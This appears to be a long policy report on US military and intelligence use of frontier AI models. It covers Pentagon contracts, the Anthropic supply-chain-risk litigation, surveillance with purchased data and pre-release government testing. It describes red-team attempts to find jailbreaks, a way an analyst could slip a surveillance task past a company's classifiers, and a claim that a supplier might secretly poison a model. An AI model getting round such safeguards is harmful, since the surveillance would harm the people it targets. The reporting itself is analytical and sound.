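Unit 8200 mainly used Microsoft for storage and ready-made AI services. American defence and intelligence agencies buy these too, but since 2025 they have also made agreements with companies that build frontier models. Those companies supply engineers, training and advice as well as software. Two of them, Google and OpenAI, once ruled out much of this work.

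### Project Maven and the companies' bans

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find vehicles, buildings and people in drone video, because its analysts could watch only a small part of the footage. Google supplied some of the software. In 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the work and promise never to build "warfare technology" (*When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Business Law Today, 2026). Google let the contract expire and adopted principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance.

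The project continued without Google. Palantir now supplies the project's main product, the Maven Smart System, which combines imagery and other intelligence. The military has added language models to systems like Maven that help its staff choose targets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a reprint of a New York Times report.

Poulson reported in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that the Pentagon had deleted public records of Maven-related contracts worth about $200 million. One was a $142 million contract with the staffing company ECS Federal for drone and satellite surveillance. A defence official said that procurement rules allow such deletions for national security.

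OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Both companies could make these changes without anyone's permission because the restrictions were their own policies, which no customer or government could enforce.

### The 2025 agreements

OpenAI signed its prototype agreement in June 2025, a month before Anthropic, Google and xAI. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that OpenAI would "prototype agentic workflows", in which software agents carry out a task in several steps with little supervision. OpenAI gave administrative and defensive examples in its announcement, such as improving how military families get health care, simplifying procurement data and supporting cyber defence.

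The documents that The Intercept obtained in September 2026 describe a wider scope for the agreements, including military intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting". Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the lawsuit, has posted them on its website.

Recorded spending is far below each agreement's $200 million ceiling. The contract database HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement at just under $2 million, about 1% of the ceiling, and shows that the Pentagon extended it from June 2026 to June 2027. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that OpenAI's largest payment on the public record comes from a separate contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. That contract is worth $3.5 million, and HigherGov describes it only as "AI platform training". These records may leave out classified spending,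 but if they are roughly right, the early payments alone can't explain why such large companies wanted the work. The companies may have been more interested in later contracts, or in what they would learn.

The Intercept's documents describe an exchange of information and staff alongside the software:

| Item | Supplier | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark datasets | The Pentagon | Test material for military uses of AI |
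| Briefings on missions and threats | The Pentagon | Meant to inform which technologies the companies develop and release |
| Plans for adopting AI | The Pentagon | The companies comment on the plans |
| Briefings on models | All four companies | Performance, case studies and future trends |
| Briefings on adversaries | Google | How adversaries of the United States use AI |
| Tabletop exercises | All four companies | Engineers and policy staff work through simulated scenarios with officials |
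| Risk forecasts | All four companies | Dangers that the next models or features might bring |
| Embedded engineers | OpenAI | Help military staff install and use its models |

The benchmark datasets could be especially useful to the companies. A benchmark is a set of tasks with known answers, so a company that has one can see which kinds of military question its model gets wrong and correct the model. Some of the improvement may carry over to the version it sells to other customers. NIST limits this benefit in its face recognition tests by keeping the photographs and running the companies' software itself. A benchmark also becomes a worse test once a company has it, because the company can train its model on the answers. The public record doesn't show which datasets the Pentagon has given the companies, or whether it has withheld others for its own tests.

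The reason given in the contracts for the risk forecasts is that AI companies have a clear view of the next developments. The companies do know more than anyone else about their own unreleased models, but they also have reasons to play down faults that could reduce sales and to emphasise dangers that make their products seem necessary. Khlaaf called this a conflict of interest. She told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far have contained little evidence and have focused on an arms race and speculative "existential" risks. She would rather the public relied on independent assessments.

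The Pentagon could use both kinds of assessment, but it reduced its own capacity to test systems when it cut its operational test office by half shortly before the 2025 awards. Khlaaf also said that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the Pentagon spent on the four awards, according to AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*.

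The clause on embedded engineers comes from a version of OpenAI's contract dated 27 February 2026, which extended the work to classified networks. It allows the engineers to work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. The other companies' equivalent contracts may contain similar clauses, but the Pentagon had not released them by September.

Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that such close cooperation casts doubt on the limits the companies say they set. She noted that the companies had signed contracts covering "autonomous systems" well before they announced that they would not allow autonomous weapons. The two positions are compatible, since an autonomous system might be a supply vehicle or a program that defends a network, but the phrase could also cover weapons.

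### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The disputed OpenAI document defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as models that are designed for national security uses and have "minimal refusal rates". The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help someone prioritise drone strikes on enemy fighters, although a military planner could have a lawful reason to ask.

Military versions therefore tend to refuse less. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov, its models for national security agencies, in June 2025, it said they refuse less often when working with classified material. "Minimal" suggests a larger reduction, and Khlaaf thinks it probably means "little or no safeguards". But a company can also monitor use or block it with a separate classifier, so a model that rarely refuses can still have safeguards.

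The Intercept had asked for signed contracts only, and no document it received was marked as a draft. Another document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of the contract with the same version number as the disputed text. This evidence is significant but not conclusive, because a draft and the final text could have had the same number.

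OpenAI says it has "never agreed" to such wording, and in its public account of the deal that month, it said it was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work. The government's lawyer said the released text was not final and promised the correct one, without giving a date. The Pentagon's spokesman later made a narrower denial, saying the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract. That would be true even if the phrase had been in force for three weeks until the two sides signed the 27 February version. OpenAI's account is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without the final text.

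### GenAI.mil

Most military staff who use these models do so through GenAI.mil, for office work. The Pentagon launched the site in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow. ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026, but the dispute over usage limits kept Claude out, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The military version of ChatGPT is for unclassified work on planning, policy, logistics and administration, such as filling in travel forms.

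The Pentagon has said that in GenAI.mil's first five months, 1.3 million people wrote tens of millions of prompts and set up hundreds of thousands of agents. It also said that the site had cut many tasks "from months to days", according to DW. In a July letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) objected that the only evidence of success the Pentagon had offered was how much people used the site.

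That objection is strong because orders from above can raise use without making the tool more helpful. One official told Vincent that staff may not submit work until they have run it through AI at least once. Another, who pays for Claude at home, can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil can't be connected to email. This official also said it was impossible to build agents on the site. That is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's count of agents, unless some staff have features that others lack or the Pentagon counts very simple tools as agents.

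The models could become more useful if the Pentagon gives them more of its own data. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon told each part of the military to send its data catalogues to the Pentagon's AI office within 30 days, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). A catalogue lists what data exist and where, which helps officials find records for a project without giving an AI company the records.

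### The move to several suppliers on classified networks

In early March 2026, Claude was the only model from the four companies in use on classified systems, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Claude was first on these systems because Anthropic worked with Palantir, which already had approval for classified work. The Pentagon also used Claude to analyse imagery and other intelligence under Anthropic's own prototype agreement.

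Michael has since said that relying on one model was a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic, because the leading company can change from month to month. In February he had told technology executives that the military wanted frontier models on both its classified and unclassified networks. The Pentagon was also asking for fewer restrictions on their use, according to Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*, citing Reuters.

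On 1 May, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense. Some early reports therefore give a total of seven, while Warren's letter and the final version of the Pentagon's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* give eight.

Of the eight companies, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX build frontier models. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run clouds that can host other companies' models, and Nvidia makes most of the chips used for AI. Reflection, a start-up, had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote her letter. She asked why the Pentagon had chosen it, what terms all eight companies had accepted, and whether the military uses AI to select targets. She wrote that all the Pentagon had disclosed about the terms was that they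 allow "lawful operational use" on classified systems.

The new suppliers allowed the Pentagon to replace Claude. It moved its Maven and other Palantir work first, and by September it had nearly finished moving the rest. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either, but he had led the move, so his account is weak evidence of how well the models perform. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

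### What is known about operations

Almost everything known about the use of these models in combat comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Two people familiar with the technology said in March that American forces were using Claude in the war with Iran, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*. The Wall Street Journal reported the same month that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had used Claude for tasks including "target identification", according to The Intercept. An MIT Technology Review report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, also said Claude was used to analyse targets in Iran. The military reportedly also used Claude in the operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to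 train AI models on classified military data*.

Together these reports are good evidence that Claude was used during the war, although some of them may rely on the same sources. They are much weaker evidence about what the model did. "Target identification" could mean that Claude summarised reports about a site that officers had already chosen, ranked a list of sites, or proposed new ones. An officer might easily catch a mistake in a summary, while a mistaken target proposal could mislead everyone who later worked from it. The Pentagon has not explained how it used AI to find targets in Iran, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Anthropic couldn't explain this either, because it can't see the prompts.

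Intelligence work may be a more common use than targeting. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the models are particularly valuable for finding intercepted communications that analysts have overlooked. Analysts lose some time on false leads, but they may also find messages that nobody would otherwise have read.

### Training on classified data

Models on classified networks currently read secret documents without learning from them. A small industry supplies the software that controls which documents each user can see. Nicolas Chaillan, the founder of Ask Sage, told Fortune (2026) that this software was "probably a $2 billion market", though he sells one of the products.

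The Pentagon plans to train copies of the companies' models on classified data in accredited data centres. Earlier contracts let companies train computer vision models on military data, but apparently not language models on classified data. A model trained on years of battlefield assessments might recognise a pattern that no single document describes and give better answers about situations similar to past secret operations. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon intends to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the trained models perform.

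The main danger is a leak inside the government. Engadget reports that Aalok Mehta, who has led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that if the whole Pentagon used one such model, staff could learn things from it that they were not cleared to know. For example, if the training data included reports from an informant in a foreign port, a logistics officer who asked about unloading times there might get an answer based on those reports. The officer would not know that the information was secret, and the model could not flag it.

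The safest remedy is to restrict the trained model to people cleared for everything in its training data, which would exclude most of the staff it was meant to help. The Pentagon could instead train a separate copy for each group of users, but it would have to pay for each one and retrain them all whenever it adopted a newer model. Filtering the model's answers would be cheaper, but the filter would have to recognise a secret however the model phrased it.

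The published accounts don't say who would own the trained model. The company would probably own the weights it started with, but training would change them using the government's classified data. Neither side could easily use its contribution without the other's. If the trained model never leaves the classified network, the company can't sell it, but its cleared engineers could still learn which training methods work. As of early December 2026, there were no public reports that the training had begun.

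### Mythos and the shortage of chips

The National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications, kept using an Anthropic model after the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. The model, Mythos, is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released it in April 2026, initially to only a small number of agencies, banks and other firms. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the NSA to continue using it. In May, Anthropic and the government were finishing a classified contract for this work, without the "any lawful use" clause. Michael's estimate that 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic therefore probably didn't include the NSA.

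The agency kept Mythos partly because it lacked the computers to run the alternatives. The newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which require large amounts of electricity and special liquid cooling. The intelligence agencies run most of their classified models on Amazon's cloud, whose classified data centres had too few of these chips. Mythos also works better on the new chips but can run on the previous generation.

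Money alone can't solve this quickly, because classified data centres are physically separate from commercial ones and have stricter security. Amazon can't simply reassign a commercial building full of new chips for classified use. The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy chips and build the infrastructure for them, more than ten times the combined ceiling of the four 2025 agreements. Congress still had to fund the request, and in the meantime the White House began moving $800 million from other programmes. The agencies could have used newer models on unclassified networks, but former officials warned that the questions staff typed in might expose secrets.

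OpenAI also lacked permission to supply the NSA. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in March that intelligence agencies could use its models only after a further change to its Pentagon contract, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A chip shortage and the gap in OpenAI's contract thus helped Anthropic stay at the NSA while the Pentagon, the agency's parent department, was trying to remove it.

In June, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations, which means breaking into other countries' computers. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to adapt the model and guide its use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. The Financial Times relied on people familiar with the arrangement, one of whom said the model would be useful for getting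 into networks in countries such as China. TechSpot noted that it was unclear whether the agency had used Mythos in a live operation or whether the engineers had taken part in one. The reports are therefore stronger evidence that the NSA was preparing the model for such operations than that it had already used it in one.

The engineers may know far more about how the NSA uses Mythos than Anthropic learned about the Pentagon's use of Claude. But they presumably work under secrecy rules, like Google's Israeli staff with security clearances, and may not be allowed to tell Anthropic what they see.

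## Can a company limit how a government uses its model?

Anthropic tried to limit the Pentagon's use of Claude through contract terms. In response, the Pentagon tried to cut the company off from military contractors as well as from Pentagon work. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's main demand and says its own safeguards will prevent the uses it objects to. Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether the government could lawfully treat Anthropic as a security risk.

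### The "any lawful use" clause

An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits set by the company. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept one in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy that ordered officials to put the clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

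Anthropic already gave the military more freedom than it gave other customers. Its policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. During the talks, the company agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

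Amodei gave his reasons in emails to Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also said that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

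One of Michael's objections was to how the Pentagon would get exceptions. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted to cross one of the two lines. No commander would want to depend on a supplier answering the phone during an attack. But the Pentagon would have had to call only about uses that the terms otherwise banned, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions.

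Anthropic couldn't see or block the Pentagon's prompts, so it could learn of a breach of the two bans only by asking, and its questions were held against it. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to another software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The court record doesn't show whether the executive doubted the model's abilities or the morality of the operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to what the military had done.

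### The deadline and the designations

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but added that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which implied that Claude was a danger to national security, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions, which implied that Claude was essential.

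On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had repeatedly offered in his emails to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, that would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails. He also told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

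Other agencies began cutting ties within hours. The NNSA, which had worked with Anthropic on the nuclear classifier, sent the company stop-work orders. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

The formal justification came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording and said, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. Anthropic sued on 9 March, filing two lawsuits because the Pentagon had relied on two different supply chain laws, as Lawfare explained.

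### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day of the deadline. The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes". But OpenAI says it won't allow them to be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system.

OpenAI relies on its cloud-only set-up, its own safeguards and its cleared staff to enforce those limits. It says its classifiers let it check for itself whether the Pentagon has broken them. OpenAI argues that this approach offers better protection than that of other companies, which it says have reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. The court's findings about Claude support this criticism in Anthropic's case.

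In an internal memo published by the news site The Information, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said about them "straight up lies". He may not be impartial, since OpenAI is a competitor that had just won work his own company was losing. But outsiders can't check OpenAI's account, because the Pentagon has blacked out the contract's section on oversight.

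A more specific objection is that the contract mostly repeats existing rules. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause prohibits nothing if no rule requires human control. The contract also cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban such weapons.

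OpenAI replies that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on the weapon itself, which the cloud-only arrangement rules out. This argument is persuasive for a drone that has to keep working after an enemy jams its radio, but less so for a system in which a model in the cloud chooses the targets and sends their coordinates to missiles.

The government could also change the rules. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes can't loosen the limits. The published wording clearly supports this only for the weapons directive, which it cites by date. The phrase "applicable law" has no date, and would normally mean the law in force at the time of use. An unpublished clause may settle which version applies.

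OpenAI could end the contract over a breach, but Anthropic's experience suggests that doing so could seriously harm the company. OpenAI opposed Anthropic's designation and asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms it had.

On 2 March, OpenAI announced a contract amendment that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon promised that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement, but the published contract language does not include that promise.

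### Purchased data

The amendment addressed a gap in American surveillance law. Many phone apps pass their users' locations to advertising companies and data brokers, which sell the data. Government agencies can buy it without a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of a phone's movements from a phone company. Agencies have argued that the ruling doesn't cover data that anyone can buy.

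The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency took that position in a 2021 memo to Congress. It said its staff had searched purchased data for the locations of phones in the United States five times in two and a half years, each time with special permission. At that rate, such searches affect few people. But people are protected partly because the searches take work, and a model that can search millions of records and look up the people behind them removes much of that work. Amodei seems to have meant this kind of change when he said the law had not kept up.

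A Pentagon spokesperson said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the Pentagon did not want to do it, according to Fox News. Even if that statement is sincere, it may not rule out analysing purchased data, which the government could regard as lawful and not as surveillance.

### One request under five sets of terms

Suppose a Pentagon analyst loads a table of purchased phone locations and asks a model who attended a protest in an American city on Saturday afternoon. The table lists a code for each phone, with times and coordinates, but no names. Using ordinary data analysis at each step, the model finds 3,000 phones that were in the square during the protest, works out where each phone usually is overnight, and matches those addresses to names in public records.

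| Terms | Do they forbid the request? | Could the company notice? |
|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" | Only if the request is illegal | The clause gives it no right to check |
| OpenAI's first wording | Unclear | Perhaps, through its classifiers or staff |
| OpenAI's amended wording | Almost certainly | Perhaps, through its classifiers or staff |
| Anthropic's ban | Probably | No, on the Pentagon's classified networks |
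| Anthropic's reported NSA contract | Yes, if it covers purchased data | Unknown |

An "any lawful use" clause would not automatically allow the request. Intelligence rules require an authorised purpose for collecting information about Americans, and the Privacy Act restricts records of how people exercise free speech. An analyst who made the request out of curiosity about the protesters would be breaking the rules. But if the analyst said a foreign agent might be in the crowd, government lawyers could approve the search, and the company would have no say.

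OpenAI's first wording required intelligence work to comply with existing law and with directives that call for a foreign intelligence purpose. It also banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. A lawyer could argue that a search limited to one square on one afternoon is not unconstrained, and that data anyone can buy are not private. If an analyst worked in base security rather than intelligence, the foreign-purpose requirement might not apply.

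The amended wording rules out most of these excuses, because the analyst has deliberately asked for the names of people at a protest and is using purchased data to find them. Since the amendment covers only intentional surveillance, the best remaining excuse is that the analyst was looking for a foreign agent and identified Americans by accident. That is much more plausible for a search for one suspect than for a request for the names of everyone who attended.

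OpenAI would still have to notice the breach. Its classifiers might flag the word "protest" or coordinates in an American city, but they can't easily distinguish data the government bought from data it obtained with a warrant. The analyst could also ask for a general program that lists every phone in a given area and then run it on another computer, so OpenAI would see only a routine programming request.

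Whether Anthropic's ban applies depends on what "mass" means. The Pentagon could say that one protest is too small to count as "mass". Anthropic could answer that the search covers everyone in the table, including the millions who stayed at home. But on a classified network, Anthropic would not learn of the request, so it could not make this argument. Claude might refuse because of its training, but the government version refuses less often than the commercial one.

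The classified contract that Anthropic was negotiating for the NSA in May reportedly excludes Americans' data. Such a rule is easier to apply because it depends on which data the analyst loads, not the reason for loading it. The table of phone locations would be off limits whatever the analyst planned to ask. The rule would work less well for intercepted foreign messages, because the agency may not know which people in them are American. The exact wording and any arrangement for checking compliance are secret.

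### The California ruling

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled on the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. That statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Judge Lin held that Congress meant secret hostile acts, such as hiding malicious code. Anthropic, by contrast, had stated its contract terms openly.

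She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. The statute requires that Congress receive a discussion of less drastic measures, but Hegseth's letters contained only a standard sentence saying that none was available. The Pentagon could have removed Claude through ordinary procurement. Its regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it instead.

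The government's reasons also changed during the case. Michael warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but a week later wrote only about the danger of updates. The government's lawyers eventually argued that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. They conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and the only difference they identified was a loss of trust.

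Judge Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. A response might have mattered, because Anthropic could have explained that it had no way to switch Claude off.

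The judge struck down the designation and the contractor ban, which the government admitted had no basis in law. She also said she would stop agencies from carrying out Trump's order. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

### The appeals court ruling

The second case concerned 41 U.S.C. 4713, a 2018 law that sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, three of its judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the challenge. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

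At the hearing in May, two of the judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, suggested that AI's unpredictability might be reason enough for concern. Katsas said a model "might not work in ways the government wants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The concern is fair, but it applies to every frontier model, including those that have replaced Claude.

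On 25 September, the same two judges upheld the designation, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to "deny" or disrupt its use. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, the majority gave these words their neutral meanings. "Manipulate" can mean to control skilfully, and "deny" can mean to decline to allow. The majority said what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", so a company that restricts what its model will do can meet the definition without any hostile intent.

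Henderson read the same verbs as describing sabotage by "nefarious actors" using deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable, even if it has done nothing secret or hostile.

Her warning is relevant to OpenAI, which says it can detect and prevent forbidden uses while its system is running. Anthropic couldn't do this on the Pentagon's networks. On the majority's reading, the more effective a company's controls are, the more easily they could count as a supply chain risk. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's safeguards, so it evidently doesn't see every such control as a threat. But a supplier that cut off the military over a breach of its terms, as Microsoft did with Israel's defence ministry, could be designated a supply chain risk.

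The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. It agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the designation had harmed the company, but found no causal link between the two. According to an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the judges noted that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding and had still won a Pentagon agreement in 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and it acted only when he refused the clause.

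### Why both rulings can stand

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Key words | An "adversary" may "subvert" a system | Someone may "manipulate" a product |
| Hostile intent | Required | Not required, by two votes to one |
| Measures reviewed | The designation, Trump's order and the contractor ban | The designation |
| Motive found | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |

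The difference in the statutes explains much of the disagreement. Only the older statute uses the word "adversary", which is hard to apply to an American company negotiating in the open. The courts also reviewed different measures. A refused contract term is a plausible reason for removing Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from using Claude in their unrelated business.

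The two rulings conflict on motive, though. The timing can't show whether the government was reacting to the refusal or the criticism, because Amodei refused the clause in a public statement. Michael's memo cites both. Judge Lin required the government to prove it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, and she found that it hadn't proved this. The appeals judges treated the hostile language in Hegseth's announcement as rhetoric around a contract dispute. Their explanation seems reasonable for the exclusion they reviewed, but Judge Lin's seems stronger for the wider measures.

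Neither court has authority over the other. The California ruling left civilian agencies free to use Claude, while the Washington ruling keeps it out of the Pentagon's supply chain. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. An appeal against the California ruling would go to the Ninth Circuit, which could agree with either court on motive. The government had already appealed to the Ninth Circuit over Judge Lin's preliminary order in March, but both parties agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled.

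### Who should decide?

The best argument for the Pentagon is democratic. Voters choose the president, and Congress writes the laws and controls the budget, while nobody elects the head of an AI company. If each supplier could add its own rules, the military would have to check several private policies before an operation, and a company could change its policy at any time. In a statement published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, the institute's Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says it can't expect to become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The institute filed the only outside brief that supported the government in the Washington case.

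This argument is strongest where Congress has considered a use and allowed it. It is weaker for purchased data, where the government relies on its own reading of a ruling on a different issue, and for secret programmes, which voters can't judge because they don't know about them.

Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows where its product fails. Amodei told Michael that his proposals came from an understanding of "how these particular models behave", not from second-guessing the military. An aircraft maker that warned against flying above a certain height would not be taking over the air force. The argument fits autonomous weapons well, since the company has tested Claude and thinks it would make mistakes. It fits surveillance less well, because a model that identified protesters perfectly would be more dangerous to them, and Anthropic's main objection there is about what the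 government should be allowed to do.

That objection has to rest on the company's freedom not to sell. Thayer and Anthropic agree that this freedom exists, and Lawfare has argued that the government can drop a supplier without extraordinary powers. If each side had used only those rights, Anthropic would have lost only its Pentagon work. Using the Defense Production Act, as the government threatened, would have removed the company's freedom to refuse, and the contractor ban would have made refusal ruinous.

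Refusing to sell has a limited effect when other companies will supply the same thing. The Pentagon has replaced Claude with models from companies that accepted its terms, so Anthropic's refusal has not stopped the military from using AI for either purpose. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that others in the industry share its concerns. OpenAI added the ban on tracking Americans with purchased data three days after Anthropic's deadline passed. OpenAI says it only wanted to make its principles clear, but the public argument over surveillance probably made that wording easier to get.

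## What do governments gain from testing models before release?

Pre-release testing tells officials what a new model can do while there is still time to strengthen its safeguards or prepare defences against its misuse. It now also lets some agencies start using a model early. Companies mostly take part by choice. In June 2026, however, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release, although government testers had already examined the safeguards on one of them.

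### What testers receive and measure

CAISI made its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, also tests models by agreement with their developers.

Testers measure a model's abilities on a version with reduced safeguards, because a model that refuses to attack a test network may still have the skill to do it. They use the ordinary version to see how hard its safeguards are to defeat.

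In December 2024, the British institute and CAISI (then called the US AI Safety Institute) published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model, which they had tested before its release. The American team gave it 40 publicly available cybersecurity challenges, which are self-contained exercises with a checkable answer. The model solved 45% of them and the best comparison model solved 35%, a difference of only four challenges, which is too small to be sure that o1 was better. Short exercises also don't show whether a model can carry out a long attack on a defended network. The scores are useful mainly as a baseline for judging later models, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the company describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

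Testing safeguards is more open-ended, because failing to find a way through doesn't prove that none exists. Before the release of Claude Fable 5, the US government, the British institute, private firms and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours trying to get around its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, though Anthropic had warned that someone would probably find one eventually.

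Specialists from across the US government can join CAISI's tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The developer can use the findings to improve its model. The public learns much less. CAISI's announcement in May gave the number of evaluations but no results. CAISI also did not announce any power to delay a release. If its testers find something alarming, they can warn the developer and other officials, but under a voluntary agreement the developer decides how to respond.

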